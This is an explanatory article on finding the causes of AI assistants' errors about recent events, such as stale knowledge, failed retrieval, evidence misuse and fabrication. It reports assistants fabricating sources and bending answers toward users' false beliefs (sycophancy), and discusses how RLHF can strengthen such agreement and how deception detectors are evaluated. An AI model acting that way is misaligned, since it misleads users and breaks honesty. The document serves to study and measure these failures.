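# Finding the cause when an AI assistant with web search gets recent facts wrong: outdated knowledge, failed retrieval, fabrication or tailoring to the user

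## How an assistant answers a question about recent events, and where it can go wrong

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini combine a language model, which produces text from patterns it absorbed in training, with tools for searching the web or a store of documents. Developers added search largely to keep answers current, since a model takes in nothing new about the world once its training ends. Assistants still get recent facts wrong. The cause may be old training data, a search that never ran or that brought back the wrong pages, evidence that the model ignored or made up, or an answer bent towards the person asking, and the wrong answer can look the same in every case. *Error attribution* means assigning a wrong answer to its cause. (Much of the same literature uses "attribution" for the citing of sources, which is a different matter.)

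In late May 2025 the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT, in Swedish, who the pope was. ChatGPT named Francis, although he had died on 21 April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. It cited a Yle page that contained the correct answer. In the same exercise the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Copilot what NATO does. Copilot wrote that the alliance had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined, although Sweden had joined in 2024, bringing the number to 32. Copilot had accurately reported the source it cited, a 2023 CBC story.

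Both answers come from a test of four assistants by public broadcasters, reported in the European Broadcasting Union's (EBU) *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a companion catalogue of failures by the BBC and the EBU, lists them one after the other under the heading of out-of-date information. Each is a *stale answer*, one that was once true and no longer is, but they share only this symptom and have different causes. ChatGPT cited a page with the right name but wrote the wrong one, so a fresher page would not have helped. Telling Copilot to follow its sources more closely would not have corrected its answer, because it had already followed its source.

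### Stored knowledge and the training cutoff

The pope question can be followed through the whole system, starting with the model's *stored knowledge*, which is whatever the model can answer from its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) without looking anything up. Stored knowledge ends at the *training cutoff*, the date after which the model has no training data. In May 2025, the free version of ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o, which the BBC had already tested in an earlier round in December 2024. Its training text very probably included more than a decade of articles calling Francis the pope. The wording of such articles doesn't show whether they are out of date, because "the current pope" reads the same in an article from 2019 as in one from last week.

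Every assistant's built-in knowledge is already some months old at release, because developers first have to collect and filter the text, train the model on it, then tune and test the result. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page gives that model a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026, and AWS's *GPT-6 Astra* page says Amazon launched it on its cloud service Bedrock on 8 September, more than four months later. The gap then widens for as long as the model stays in service. Anthropic's *Models overview* of November 2026 lists a knowledge cutoff of June 2026 for all four current Claude models, including the newest, Fable 5.2.

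Training data also covers a model's last months unevenly, which a single cutoff date doesn't show. Anthropic distinguishes the end of the training data from the reliable knowledge cutoff, which its *Claude Fable 5.1* page defines as the date through which knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the older and smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable cutoff is February 2025, while Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the end of the data at July 2025. One likely reason for such gaps is that people keep writing about a month long after it ends, so the newest events are thinly covered when collection stops. Pope Leo's election falls between Haiku's two dates, so the training data may well include it but would have far more text about his predecessor.

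### The search decision

The system then makes the *search decision*, choosing whether to search or answer from stored knowledge. According to OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may search automatically when a question would benefit from current information, and the user can also start a search manually. Anthropic's developer page *Web search tool* gives more specific criteria. Claude searches for recent events, prices, scores, and facts about people, organisations or products that might have changed. It answers directly on established facts, mathematics and basic science.

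The pope question could fall on either side of that line. It looks like an encyclopedia question, and its answer stayed the same for twelve years. Nothing in the model's stored knowledge marks that answer as out of date, so the system has to infer from the kind of question that there may be a new pope. If it doesn't make that inference, it answers from its weights without searching, and the user gets an outdated name. The name is wrong because the model's training cutoff is old, but the error reaches the user because the system didn't search. A newer model would only postpone the problem until the next conclave.

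Some missing searches are caused by settings or limits rather than the model's misjudgement. A workplace administrator may have turned search off, or the user may have reached their plan's limit. Developers who build on Claude can write standing instructions that make it search more or less readily, and can cap searches per turn. Failed searches count toward that cap. When a search fails, the API still returns its ordinary success code and puts the error inside the response. A search that matches nothing counts as a success and returns an empty list of results. If the application then shows an answer from the model's stored knowledge, the user may be unable to tell that a search was attempted.

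### The query and the ranking of results

An assistant rarely sends the user's exact words to a search engine. In OpenAI's example, a biotech researcher asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might first search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then, after looking at the results, for "CHS-114 conference 2025". The rewritten queries add a year and the name of a compound, neither of which the user typed. If the year is out of date, the search is more likely to return old pages. Searching for "Pope Francis" instead of "current pope" would have the same effect, because the query already contains the outdated answer that the search was supposed to correct.

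The search engine can return only what it has indexed. Some companies, schools and public bodies use a version of ChatGPT that searches OpenAI's stored copies of pages instead of the live web. OpenAI's *Offline web search for ChatGPT workspaces* says that these copies may be older than the live pages, that OpenAI doesn't promise to refresh any particular page on a schedule, and that results may not include when OpenAI stored the copy. New or rarely visited pages are among the most likely to be missing, and recent facts often appear first on new pages. The screen may not show a separate sign that a workspace uses this kind of search. Two people can therefore ask the same model the same question on the same day, and one may get an answer based on older pages.

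Ranking then determines which of the indexed pages the model sees. Claude's search tool attaches a "page age" to each result, but this is the date of the site's last update, so a layout change can make a paragraph from 2023 look current. An error is a *retrieval failure* when a search has run but returned no document containing the current answer.

Copilot's NATO answer looks like a retrieval failure, but the broadcasters began each question by asking it to use their own material where possible. That request could have led it to choose an old CBC story over, say, NATO's own list of members. The published answer also shows only the source that Copilot cited. If the search also returned a newer page giving 32 members and Copilot didn't use it, then retrieval worked and the fault lies in how Copilot used the results.

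### Reading the results and writing the answer

The model may not see all of a page that a search finds. Search tools may pass on only short extracts, and reading the full page can take a separate step. In newer versions of Claude's search tool, the model writes and runs a small program to filter the results, then reads only what the program keeps. This saves money on long searches, but the program can discard the sentence the model needs, even though the search found it.

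That possibility makes the cause of the error in the pope example uncertain. An *evidence-use failure* occurs when the search returns the right evidence but the answer does not follow it. ChatGPT's answer is a clear example if the text that the search tool returned included the passage about Leo. If the tool returned an extract without that passage, the error was a retrieval failure. The citation does not settle the question, because it shows which page the assistant linked but not whether the model received the relevant lines.

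Copilot's answer about the pope leaves less doubt about the cause. When the broadcaster NOS asked it in Dutch, Copilot wrote that the current pope was Francis and also that he had died on 21 April 2025, citing the same Wikipedia article for both statements. It included the decisive fact in its answer but did not conclude that Francis was no longer pope. NOS asked Gemini the same question, and it named Francis without citing a source and suggested looking for articles about him on the NOS website. The reply doesn't show whether Gemini had searched. The three assistants gave the same wrong name within three days, but the visible evidence about the cause is good in one case, fair in another and almost nil in the third.

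An answer can also be fabricated. When CBC asked whether Türkiye is in the EU, ChatGPT linked to a nonexistent Wikipedia article on the "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040". The EU has no official policy of that name. Most people would call this a hallucination, but *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of ways to correct models without retraining them, distinguishes two senses of the word. A hallucination can be a statement that is unfaithful to the source the model was working from, or one that is false. In Huang's example, a passage names the previous holder of an office, and someone asks who holds it today. A model that copies the name is faithful to the passage but wrong. If it gives the newer name from memory instead, it may be right, but the passage does not support its answer.

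Copilot's NATO answer was a hallucination in the second sense but not the first. A word this broad is of little use for finding causes. From here on, *fabrication* and "hallucination" both mean an answer that neither the retrieved documents nor any past or present fact supports. The invented EU policy is a fabrication, but the answer "Francis" is not, because he had been pope.

Even this narrower distinction can be hard to make. The *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* lists as fabricated ChatGPT's claim that farmers in Shropshire and parts of Dorset had to keep poultry indoors because of bird flu. The BBC's evaluator objected that places such as Shropshire had no such order on the date of the answer, and that the claim was not in the cited article. Neither objection rules out an order some months earlier. If there was one, that part of the answer was outdated and probably came from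 old text rather than invention. An evaluator therefore has to check whether a claim used to be true before calling it a fabrication.

### Where the user comes in

The answer can also depend on who is asking, because assistants have a good deal of information about their users. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, stored files and connected apps such as Gmail among the sources that can shape a response, depending on the plan and the region. The assistant also has the earlier messages in the same conversation.

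Information about the user can enter at more than one step. ChatGPT may use saved memories when it rewrites a query. For example, if a vegan in San Francisco asks for nearby restaurants, it may search for "good vegan restaurants San Francisco". It may also pass an approximate location to outside search providers, and developers using Claude can supply a city, country or time zone to localise the results. When the model then writes the answer, its input includes any opinions the user has stated.

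People want answers tailored to them when they ask about restaurants, but when they ask about the pope, tailoring can produce a *tailored error*, a wrong answer that would have been right without the information about the user or the user's beliefs. The best-known kind is *factual sycophancy*, in which the assistant moves towards a false belief that the user has stated without support. Suppose someone writes that they admire Pope Francis and hope he will visit their city, and then asks who leads the Church. The model might find Leo's name in its search and still go along with the user's belief that Francis is pope. It might also search for "Pope Francis visit 2025", find a page of old itineraries, and summarise it accurately. The search record would then show an ordinary retrieval failure, and only asking the same question without the opening remark would reveal that the user's words had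 caused it.

### Why the cause matters

Each of these errors needs a different repair. If the system should have searched and did not, the developer can make it search more readily. Retrieval failures call for better queries and a fresher index. To prevent fabrication, the assistant can check its claims before showing them, or decline to answer. Evidence-use failures need a model that gives evidence that carries a date more weight than its stored knowledge, but a repair for one of these failures can make another worse. Huang discusses a technique that compares the model's word choices with and without the retrieved passage and favours the words that the passage made more likely. This might well have led ChatGPT to name Leo in its pope answer, but it would have made Copilot more likely to say 30 in its NATO answer. A developer who knows only that the answers are out of date therefore cannot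 tell whether the model should rely more or less on what it retrieves.

Errors caused by old training data, a poor search index or a careless reading of a page will mislead a politician's supporters and opponents alike. If the answer changes with the person asking, it is unclear whether the system can be trusted to tell people what they do not want to hear. Some tailoring is innocent, as when a model treats a user's confident statement as evidence, so a wrong answer alone does not show that the system tailored its answer to gain the user's approval.

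## What would make an error motivated, and which comparisons could show it

Finding out whether an assistant bent a wrong answer towards the user takes a comparison with the answer it would have given without knowing anything about that user. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, turn this comparison into a definition. Let x be the question, u the information about the user, and g the correct answer. Write A(x, u) for the answer to which the model gives the highest probability when it has both, and A(x) for its most probable answer to the question alone. An error is tailored if

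A(x, u) ≠ g and A(x) = g.

The model answers incorrectly when it has the user information and correctly when it doesn't. Sun and colleagues call this a personalization-induced hallucination. They are describing stored histories, but the same test works for a belief that the user states in the message.

Assistants choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer and then a wrong one. Experimenters therefore apply the formula by comparing error rates over many runs. The formula also excludes cases where the model would have been wrong anyway. If someone remarks that Francis is pope, and the model would have named Francis regardless, the error does not count as tailored, even if the remark would have been enough to produce it.

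### Tailoring without a motive

A *motivated error* is a tailored error that arises because the system favours the user's approval or reaction. Many tailored errors have a more innocent explanation. The simplest is that the model took the user's words as evidence. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) argue in *BASIL* that a rational agent should treat an opinion this way.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, shows how a user's remark can lead a model to a reasonable mistake. A model that has run no search might give a newly appointed minister a 70% chance of being in office and her predecessor 30%, because its training data barely covers the month of the change. A user then writes that the predecessor is still there. If users write such things four times as often when they are true as when they are false, the odds for the new minister fall by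 a factor of four, from 7:3 to 7:12, or about 37%, so the model should now name the predecessor. That answer is wrong, and the model would have been right without the user's remark, but the calculation doesn't depend on what the user would like to hear.

A question can also assume a false belief without stating it. "What did Pope Francis say on Sunday?" assumes that Francis is still pope. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) labelled 100 real questions to chatbots and found that only about 13% had a false premise. They also compared methods for making models check premises, and in almost every setting, the methods that caught more false premises also led models to "correct" more true ones. With web search, Gemini 3 Flash correctly judged 94% of the false premises in one synthetic question set but only 76% of the true ones.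 When Wang and colleagues weighted the scores by how often false premises occur in practice, asking the question with no special checking scored best.

Going along with premises is therefore a sensible policy for most questions, and a model could learn it without any tendency to please people. *Accommodation and Epistemic Vigilance* (Cheng, Hawkins and Jurafsky, 2026) also uses the pragmatics of conversation to explain why models fail to challenge harmful beliefs. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026), a review of 70 papers, instead lists leaving a false premise uncorrected as an implicit form of sycophancy. Only 11 of the papers covered that form, while 44 covered openly giving in on a checkable fact.

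Finally, the user may have affected which pages the search returned rather than how the model read them. This could happen through the user's location, a saved memory, or a question in a less widely used language, which brings back fewer new pages. The model might then accurately summarise an old page for one user and a new page for another. Under the formula, the first user's error counts as tailored, but its cause is a retrieval failure.

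### When a change of answer is warranted

These cases call for a standard that separates reasonable deference from unreasonable deference. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, propose judging a change of answer by the support available when the model answered. Whether the new answer turned out to be correct doesn't count, because good evidence sometimes points to a wrong answer, baseless assertions are sometimes true, and the model could not have known how its answer would turn out.

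How much the user's remark should change the model's answer depends on the model's other evidence. If the model had just read a dated government page announcing the imaginary minister's appointment, it might reasonably put the chance that she is the current minister at 99%. The same remark, given the same weight as before, would then lower that chance only to about 96%. Switching to her predecessor would be unwarranted, even if the model learned the next day that the appointment had fallen through.

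Scoring by accuracy can thus mislead in both directions. Atwell and colleagues found a version of this problem. They asked models for a set of probabilities, used Bayes' rule to calculate the final estimate those probabilities implied, and measured how far the models' actual estimates were from it. They found that in models that reacted too little to evidence, the user's opinion often moved the estimate closer to the Bayesian one, and they describe this as being right for the wrong reason.

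Their method tests whether a model is consistent with itself, so it doesn't need a known correct answer. But it does need probabilities for every step, and in ordinary conversation nobody knows how informative a user's assertion is. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad leave open how much weight a model should give to a user's confidence or claimed expertise, and judge only clear cases. For recent facts, clear cases are easy to build by setting a dated official page against an unsupported claim.

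Even an unwarranted change doesn't establish a motive, because a model might put too much weight on every claim in its prompt, whoever makes it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad interpret factual sycophancy roughly this way, based on experiments that vary the source of a false claim.

### In what sense a model can have a motive

On one reading, the motive comes from training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers show people pairs of answers and ask which is better, fit a reward model that predicts these preferences, and then train the assistant towards answers with a high predicted reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when RLHF makes a model agree with false beliefs more often.

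In an idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation, and then rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. Agreement with a false belief becomes more common exactly when answers that agree with it have a higher average e^(βr) than answers that correct it. If the optimisation is weak, comparing the average rewards is enough. So if raters tend to prefer answers that share their premises, the reward model can learn this preference, and training then amplifies it.

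How much training amplifies agreement depends on how often the model agreed to begin with. If agreement earns a fixed bonus just large enough for training to double its odds, a model that used to agree with a false belief 30% of the time will agree 46% of the time, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 2% of the time. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia note that the effect nearly disappears when the original model is confident regardless of what the user thinks. On this account, facts from the last months before a training cutoff would be among the most exposed, because models have learned them only weakly.

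Here, "the model favours approval" means that training strengthened agreement because agreement earned approval. The model need not predict anyone's reaction while it writes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) make the same distinction using a dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play. The dog may be trying to make its owner believe something, or it may simply have learned that whining opens doors. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the more likely explanation. They think habit is also likely for a model trained to give wrong answers to users called Alice.

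On the sceptical reading, there is no good reason to speak of motives at all. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the risks of describing AI systems in human terms, finds no strong evidence that they have the intentionality or agency people attribute to them. It considers an argument that a model's words can refer to things in the world because the model uses a mapping between its internal states and those things. It objects that, even if this is true, it doesn't follow that the model does so intentionally. Most empirical work on sycophancy avoids the question. Ye and colleagues treat sycophancy as a pattern in what models write, because experimenters usually cannot observe intent.

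There is a further problem with belief. Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini in its instructions that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the identity. They think the instructions really changed what the model believed about itself. A user's confident remark about the pope might work in the same way, in which case the model isn't telling the user something it holds to be false. (For this reason Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, a test of lying under pressure, avoid prompts that offer new evidence.)

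A sceptic can still accept a weaker definition, based only on what the answer depends on. In this sense, an error is motivated if it would disappear once the user's approval was no longer at stake, with the evidence unchanged. We can test for this without deciding whether a model wants anything, but the test misses habits. If training for approval has made agreement automatic, the model will keep agreeing even where the user never sees the answer. If the error persists, that is therefore evidence against approval-seeking at the moment of answering, but little evidence about the training history.

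### What each cause predicts

The table below assumes that a user stated the old fact and the assistant could search but gave a wrong answer. Each column is a rerun of the question with one change. *Gold evidence* is a document known to contain the correct current answer. Removing the user's claim includes rewording a question that presupposes it. "Goes" means the cause in that row predicts a correct answer after the change, and "stays" means it predicts the same error.

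| Cause of the error | Search off | Gold evidence supplied | User's claim removed | Same claim from a third party | Answer hidden from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old stored knowledge, no search | Stays | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Retrieval failure unrelated to the user | Depends on stored knowledge | Goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| Evidence-use failure unrelated to the user | Stays if stored knowledge overrode the page | Often stays | Stays | Stays | Stays |
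| Fabrication | Stays, perhaps with other details | Usually goes | Stays | Stays | Stays |
| User's claim taken as evidence | Stays | Goes if the document is clearly stronger | Goes | Stays | Stays |
| False premise accepted | Stays | Goes if the model checks the premise against it | Goes | May go, since the claim is now open to doubt | Stays |
| Search results that depend on the user | Goes if stored knowledge is current | Goes | Goes if the claim shaped the query | Stays if the query stays the same | Stays |
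| Motivated error | Stays | May stay | Goes | Goes or becomes rarer | Goes or becomes rarer, unless agreement is a trained habit |

Removing the user's claim separates tailored errors from most others, but it cannot identify a motive, because errors from treating the claim as evidence or accepting it as a premise respond in the same way. Supplying gold evidence helps somewhat more. If the model answers correctly from a dated official page but gets the answer wrong when the user disagrees with the page, it has given the user's word too much weight. The comparisons in the last two columns test whether it did so to gain approval, but neither is conclusive.

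Atwell and colleagues point out that quoting only one outside opinion may suggest that the user shares it. The third-party condition then includes some of the effect of the user's own view, so the comparison understates that effect. The comparison can also overstate tailoring, because people know more than strangers do about their own employer or town, and extra deference to them can be a reasonable response to a better source. Telling the model that the user won't see the answer avoids this second problem, because the user is still the source but no longer the audience. This works only if the model registers the instruction. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad checked separately whether models did so when told that only a private grader would see the answer.

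The third-party comparison has already shown that similar shifts towards a user's opinion can differ considerably in how much depends on the opinion being the user's. Atwell and colleagues had models estimate how conversations would end and whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named person's, then with the user's. In GPT-4o mini, the named person's opinion raised the odds of the favoured outcome by about 38%, and attributing it to the user added only 8% more. In Claude Haiku 4.5, attributing the opinion to the user also had a small extra effect, of about 7%. In the one-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.2, the third party's opinion had practically no effect, while the user's more than tripled the odds. These were judgement tasks given to small or fairly old models without search, so the figures don't carry over to questions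 about the news. They suggest, however, that a small model's deference may need a different explanation from a larger one's.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are made up. An experimenter asks an assistant about facts that have recently changed, with 200 runs in each of three conditions. The assistant gives the old answer in 20 runs (10%) when the question is neutral, 60 runs (30%) when the user asserts the old fact, and 56 runs (28%) when the user mentions that somebody else asserted it.

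The user's claim raises the error rate by 20 percentage points. The standard error of this difference is

√(0.10 × 0.90/200 + 0.30 × 0.70/200) ≈ 0.039,

and multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% interval of about 8 points either way, from 12 to 28. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that size, so some of the errors are tailored. (The formula assumes independent runs. Twenty questions asked ten times each would carry less information than 200 different questions, and the interval would usually be wider.)

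The user and the third party differ by only 2 points, with an interval of about 9 points either way. The true difference might be zero. It might also be as much as 11 points, more than half of the whole effect, so the experiment hasn't shown that the source makes no difference. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap between 28% and 30% at the usual 5% significance level, the experimenter would need

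(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.28 × 0.72)/0.02² ≈ 8,000

runs per condition, forty times as many. A gap of 5 points would need about 1,250. Putting the same questions in both conditions and comparing them pair by pair can reduce these numbers. Still, a study with a few hundred runs per condition can find a strong effect of the claim and remain almost blind to a modest effect of whose claim it is, and the second effect is the one that bears on motive.

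### How many of the errors the claim caused

Some of the 60 errors under the user's claim would have happened anyway. The *probability of necessity* is the probability that an error would not have occurred without the claim, given that the claim was present and the error did occur. Nobody can observe it directly, because each run takes place either with the claim or without it. Tian and Pearl, in *Probabilities of Causation* (2000), showed what the error rates nevertheless imply. If the experimenter assigns runs to conditions at random, then

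probability of necessity ≥ 1 − 1/RR,

where RR, the relative risk, is the error rate with the claim divided by the rate without it. Here RR is 30/10 = 3, so the claim was necessary for at least two thirds of the errors.

Without the claim, about 20 of these 200 runs would have gone wrong. Even if all 20 are among the 60 observed errors, the other 40 would not have happened without the claim.

The true share could be higher, up to 100%. A remark that Francis is pope may sometimes prompt the assistant to check, and so prevent an error. If the claim prevented all 20 original errors, it also caused all 60 new ones. The share is exactly two thirds only if the claim never prevents an error, an assumption Tian and Pearl call monotonicity.

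None of this identifies which errors are among the 40, but for an error picked at random from the 60, the claim was more likely than not the cause. Courts have used similar reasoning, often taking a relative risk above 2 as the test for legal responsibility, which Tian and Pearl consider a conservative reading of "more probable than not". Sampling error also makes the guaranteed share in the example uncertain. With 200 runs per condition, the 95% interval for the relative risk is about 1.9 to 4.8, which puts the guaranteed share between about 47% and 79%.

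The same calculation can set limits on the share of errors that depend on the claim being the user's own. The error rate is 30% when the claim is the user's and 28% when it is a third party's, so the lower limit is 1 − 28/30, or about 7%. That would be 4 of the 60 errors, but the 2-point difference may be pure chance. The upper limit is again 100%, because different runs could be failing in the two conditions, so even equal error rates would not prove that the errors have the same causes.

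All of this is harder with records of live use, because nobody assigns users to conditions at random. People who state an outdated belief probably ask more often about things that have just changed, and those questions are difficult anyway. If the assistant would have got 15% of their questions wrong without the remark, instead of 10%, the guaranteed share drops from two thirds to a half. Tian and Pearl give a correction for this, but it requires experimental data as well as the records.

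More detailed data can narrow the range. *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"* (Kuroki, 2012) does this with covariates, which are other measured features of each case. In the example, suppose half the questions are about offices and half about prices, and the claim raises errors from 2% to 50% on offices but lowers them from 18% to 10% on prices. The overall error rates are still 10% without the claim and 30% with it, but at least 48 of the 50 errors on offices would not have happened without the claim. The minimum therefore rises from 40 of the 60 errors to 48. Partial knowledge of how the causes are connected can also narrow the range, according to *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026).

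### Errors with several causes

Testing whether a factor was necessary is a poor guide when an error has more than one sufficient cause. Suppose a search about the pope returns only old pages, the user also insists on Francis, and either would be enough to make the model give the wrong name. Removing the user's claim doesn't correct the answer, because the old pages remain, and neither does supplying gold evidence if the model still defers to the user. The probability of necessity is zero for each factor, so each looks harmless when tested alone, and the model answers Leo only when both are changed. The formula from Sun and colleagues also misses the error, since the model is wrong even without the user information.

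When an assistant answers from old stored knowledge without searching, either newer training data or a search would have prevented the error. The outdated knowledge and the missing search were both necessary for the error, so a count that assigns each error to every necessary cause would count this one twice. Shares of blame therefore need not add up to 100%. Attributing 40% of errors to retrieval and 60% to everything else requires a further rule, such as blaming the first step that failed, and a different rule would give different percentages.

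One cause can also lead to another, as when a user's fond remark about Francis prompts the assistant to search for his old itineraries. Removing the remark corrects the answer, and so does supplying gold evidence, but the same would happen if the two causes had arisen separately. Removing the remark while keeping the original search results can distinguish the two cases. If the error remains, the remark caused it through the search, and the model's deference to the user played no part in writing the answer.

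For sufficient causes, Tian and Pearl define a companion quantity, the *probability of sufficiency*, which is the probability that adding the claim would produce an error in a run that was correct without it. In the invented example, 180 neutral runs were correct, and the claim would have turned between 40 and 60 of them into errors, or 22% to 33%. This measure covers only runs that were correct without the claim, so other causes of error don't hide the claim's effect.

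Finding the causes of a particular set of failures requires changing factors in combination. Testing every combination of two factors, each present or absent, takes four conditions. Four factors take sixteen, or 3,200 runs at 200 runs per condition. A record of what the assistant did can reduce that number considerably by ruling out factors. For example, if no search ran, old search results cannot have contributed to the answer.

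## Question sets whose answers change over time

The comparisons above need questions with a known correct answer and a known date when it became correct. Researchers collect such questions in sets called benchmarks, and how they build a set limits what an evaluator can learn from a wrong answer.

*HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025) divides time-sensitive questions by whether they name a date. The answer to "Who was the President of the USA in 2023?" never changes, but somebody has to update the answer key for "Who is the President of the USA?" whenever a new president takes office.

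### Answer keys that expire

RealTimeQA and FreshQA helped to make the undated question a standard test. Kasai and colleagues published RealTimeQA in 2023, with questions from news websites. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives RealTimeQA's size as about 5,000 questions. Vu and colleagues published FreshQA in 2024, with 600 questions that they wrote by hand. Both teams updated their material so that a model couldn't rely on what it had memorised. FreshQA also labels questions by whether the answer never changes, changes over several years, or typically changes within a year, and it marks those with a false premise, which make up about a quarter of the set.

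By 2025 the simplicity of these questions had become a drawback. In *SealQA*, Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) cite both sets as tests whose short questions the top search results answer directly, and Vu later helped build SealQA as a harder successor. Scores from different years are also difficult to compare, because the correct answers to the same questions change.

People have to update such answer keys by hand, and a set that nobody updates soon goes out of date. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, measured this in five popular older sets. They used an automated search to find the latest answers to the time-sensitive questions, then compared these with the reference answers. By July 2025, between 24% (Natural Questions) and 64% (BoolQ) of the reference answers no longer matched. One set from 2023 still listed China as the most populous country, although India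 has overtaken it. In a manual check of 105 samples, the automated answer agreed with the retrieved evidence about 90% of the time, so some of the mismatches come from lookup errors rather than outdated reference answers.

Outdated answer keys penalise more knowledgeable models by marking up-to-date answers wrong. Jiang and colleagues found that this happened on 17% to 24% of time-sensitive questions for GPT-4o mini, depending on the question set, and on 8% to 14% for the weaker Llama 3.1 8B.

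An expired answer key can also make an evaluator blame the wrong cause. Suppose an office has passed from Adams to Brown to Clark, but the key lists Brown as current and Adams as outdated. An assistant that searches and correctly answers "Clark" may appear to have fabricated the name, because it isn't in the key. An assistant that answers "Brown" from outdated stored knowledge is marked correct.

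### Recording the old answer beside the new one

An evaluator who has both the current answer and earlier ones can separate outdated answers from other errors. In *When Facts Change*, Nakshatri, Roy and colleagues (2025) built a question set for this purpose, called evolveQA, from dated product announcements by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and dated World Health Organization reports on disease outbreaks. A language model grouped passages that described the same property of the same thing at different times, such as the number of regions in which a service is available. It then wrote a question about that property and extracted an answer from each relevant document. Another model compared each response with these dated answers and labelled it current, outdated or incorrect, with about 96% accuracy against human checks.

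Nakshatri and colleagues avoided outdated answer keys by making a separate key for each training cutoff. They discarded every document published after that cutoff and kept only questions whose answers had already changed by then. This left 717 questions for the model with the earliest cutoff and 922 for those with the latest. The models answered without search.

The twelve models gave current answers to 12% to 51% of the open-ended questions, depending on the model and the subject. They gave outdated answers to 23% to 54%, and outdated answers were more common than other errors. On the Amazon material, GPT-5 mini correctly answered 55% of the control questions, which were about facts that hadn't changed, but only 30% of the questions about facts that had, so the obscurity of the subjects doesn't fully explain the errors.

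A stale answer in a closed-book test, where search is off, therefore doesn't show that the fact changed after the training cutoff. In evolveQA, the facts had all changed before the cutoff. The training data probably contained both values, and the model gave the older one, perhaps because it appeared in more text. If so, newer training data might not correct the answer. Giving the models the current date generally didn't help, but specifying which product and property the question was about raised accuracy by up to 11 percentage points.

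The same models scored between 53% and 76% when they could choose from a list of answers. For questions they had given an outdated answer to, they picked the current one from the list 32% of the time for the outbreak reports, 41% for Microsoft and 45% for Amazon. Nakshatri and colleagues conclude that the models held the newer fact but failed to recall it. Some of these choices must have been lucky, since guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time. Multiple-choice tests thus overstate how well a model would answer an ordinary question, but less so when the wrong options are formerly correct answers. Such options lowered GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy by about 15 points in two of the three subjects.

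An answer labeled "outdated" in evolveQA may be incomplete rather than false, because some of the changes add to a fact instead of replacing it. It is also unclear how far results about cloud services apply to questions about popes and ministers. *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) repeated two earlier studies of changing facts and found that the results depended strongly on the dataset.

A simpler source of questions is a table whose rows have start and end dates, which Kim, Wang and colleagues (2025) used in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering*. In a table of leaders, the country, role and date determine the name, so a program can write a database query for the current president of Brazil and get the answer from the table. GPT-4o turned the queries into ordinary questions. The resulting set, TDBench, has 7,881 questions,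 about four fifths from Wikipedia and the rest from tables on subjects such as carbon taxes and same-sex marriage laws.

Such a table also lists previous holders of an office, so an evaluator could use it to identify stale answers. Kim and colleagues instead checked the dates that models gave in their explanations. On Wikipedia questions about the present, eight models answered correctly 57% of the time on average, but gave both the right answer and the right date only 35% of the time. For example, one model named the Swedish monarch correctly but got the start of his reign wrong.

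Checking dates helps expose lucky answers. On the marriage-law questions, Granite 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, had the highest share of correct answers at 90%, ahead of GPT-4o at 84%. But it gave the right supporting date only 29% of the time, against 54% for GPT-4o. Checking dates could also help explain wrong answers. "Francis, since March 2013" has the correct date for the previous pope, which suggests outdated knowledge, whereas a name and date that match no row suggest fabrication.

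Kim and colleagues also ran tests with relevant and irrelevant table rows in the prompt, so errors there can't be retrieval failures. Some of the questions had no answer, such as which US president left office exactly six months before 20 January 2001. Models would answer Bill Clinton, whose term ended on 20 January 2001, apparently because the date in the row matched the date in the question. GPT-4o handled 62% of these unanswerable questions correctly, and Mixtral 8x7B 8%.

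### Mixing old and new documents

An assistant with search often receives pages that disagree because some are old. Ouyang and colleagues built the question set HoH to measure how much the old pages worsen the assistant's answers. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found sentences in which a fact had changed, and had a language model write questions about the changes, each with the current and the outdated answer. The set has 96,124 questions and comes with a search engine that covers the current and earlier versions of the articles.

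In one experiment, models received a passage with the current answer and several distracting passages that were on topic but didn't help. A second run added one outdated passage. The table shows the results with three distracting passages, as percentages of all answers. The remaining answers expressed uncertainty.

| Model | Correct, no outdated passage | Correct, one outdated passage | Wrong, no outdated passage | Wrong, one outdated passage |
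|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93 | 80 | 5 | 15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88 | 68 | 5 | 20 |
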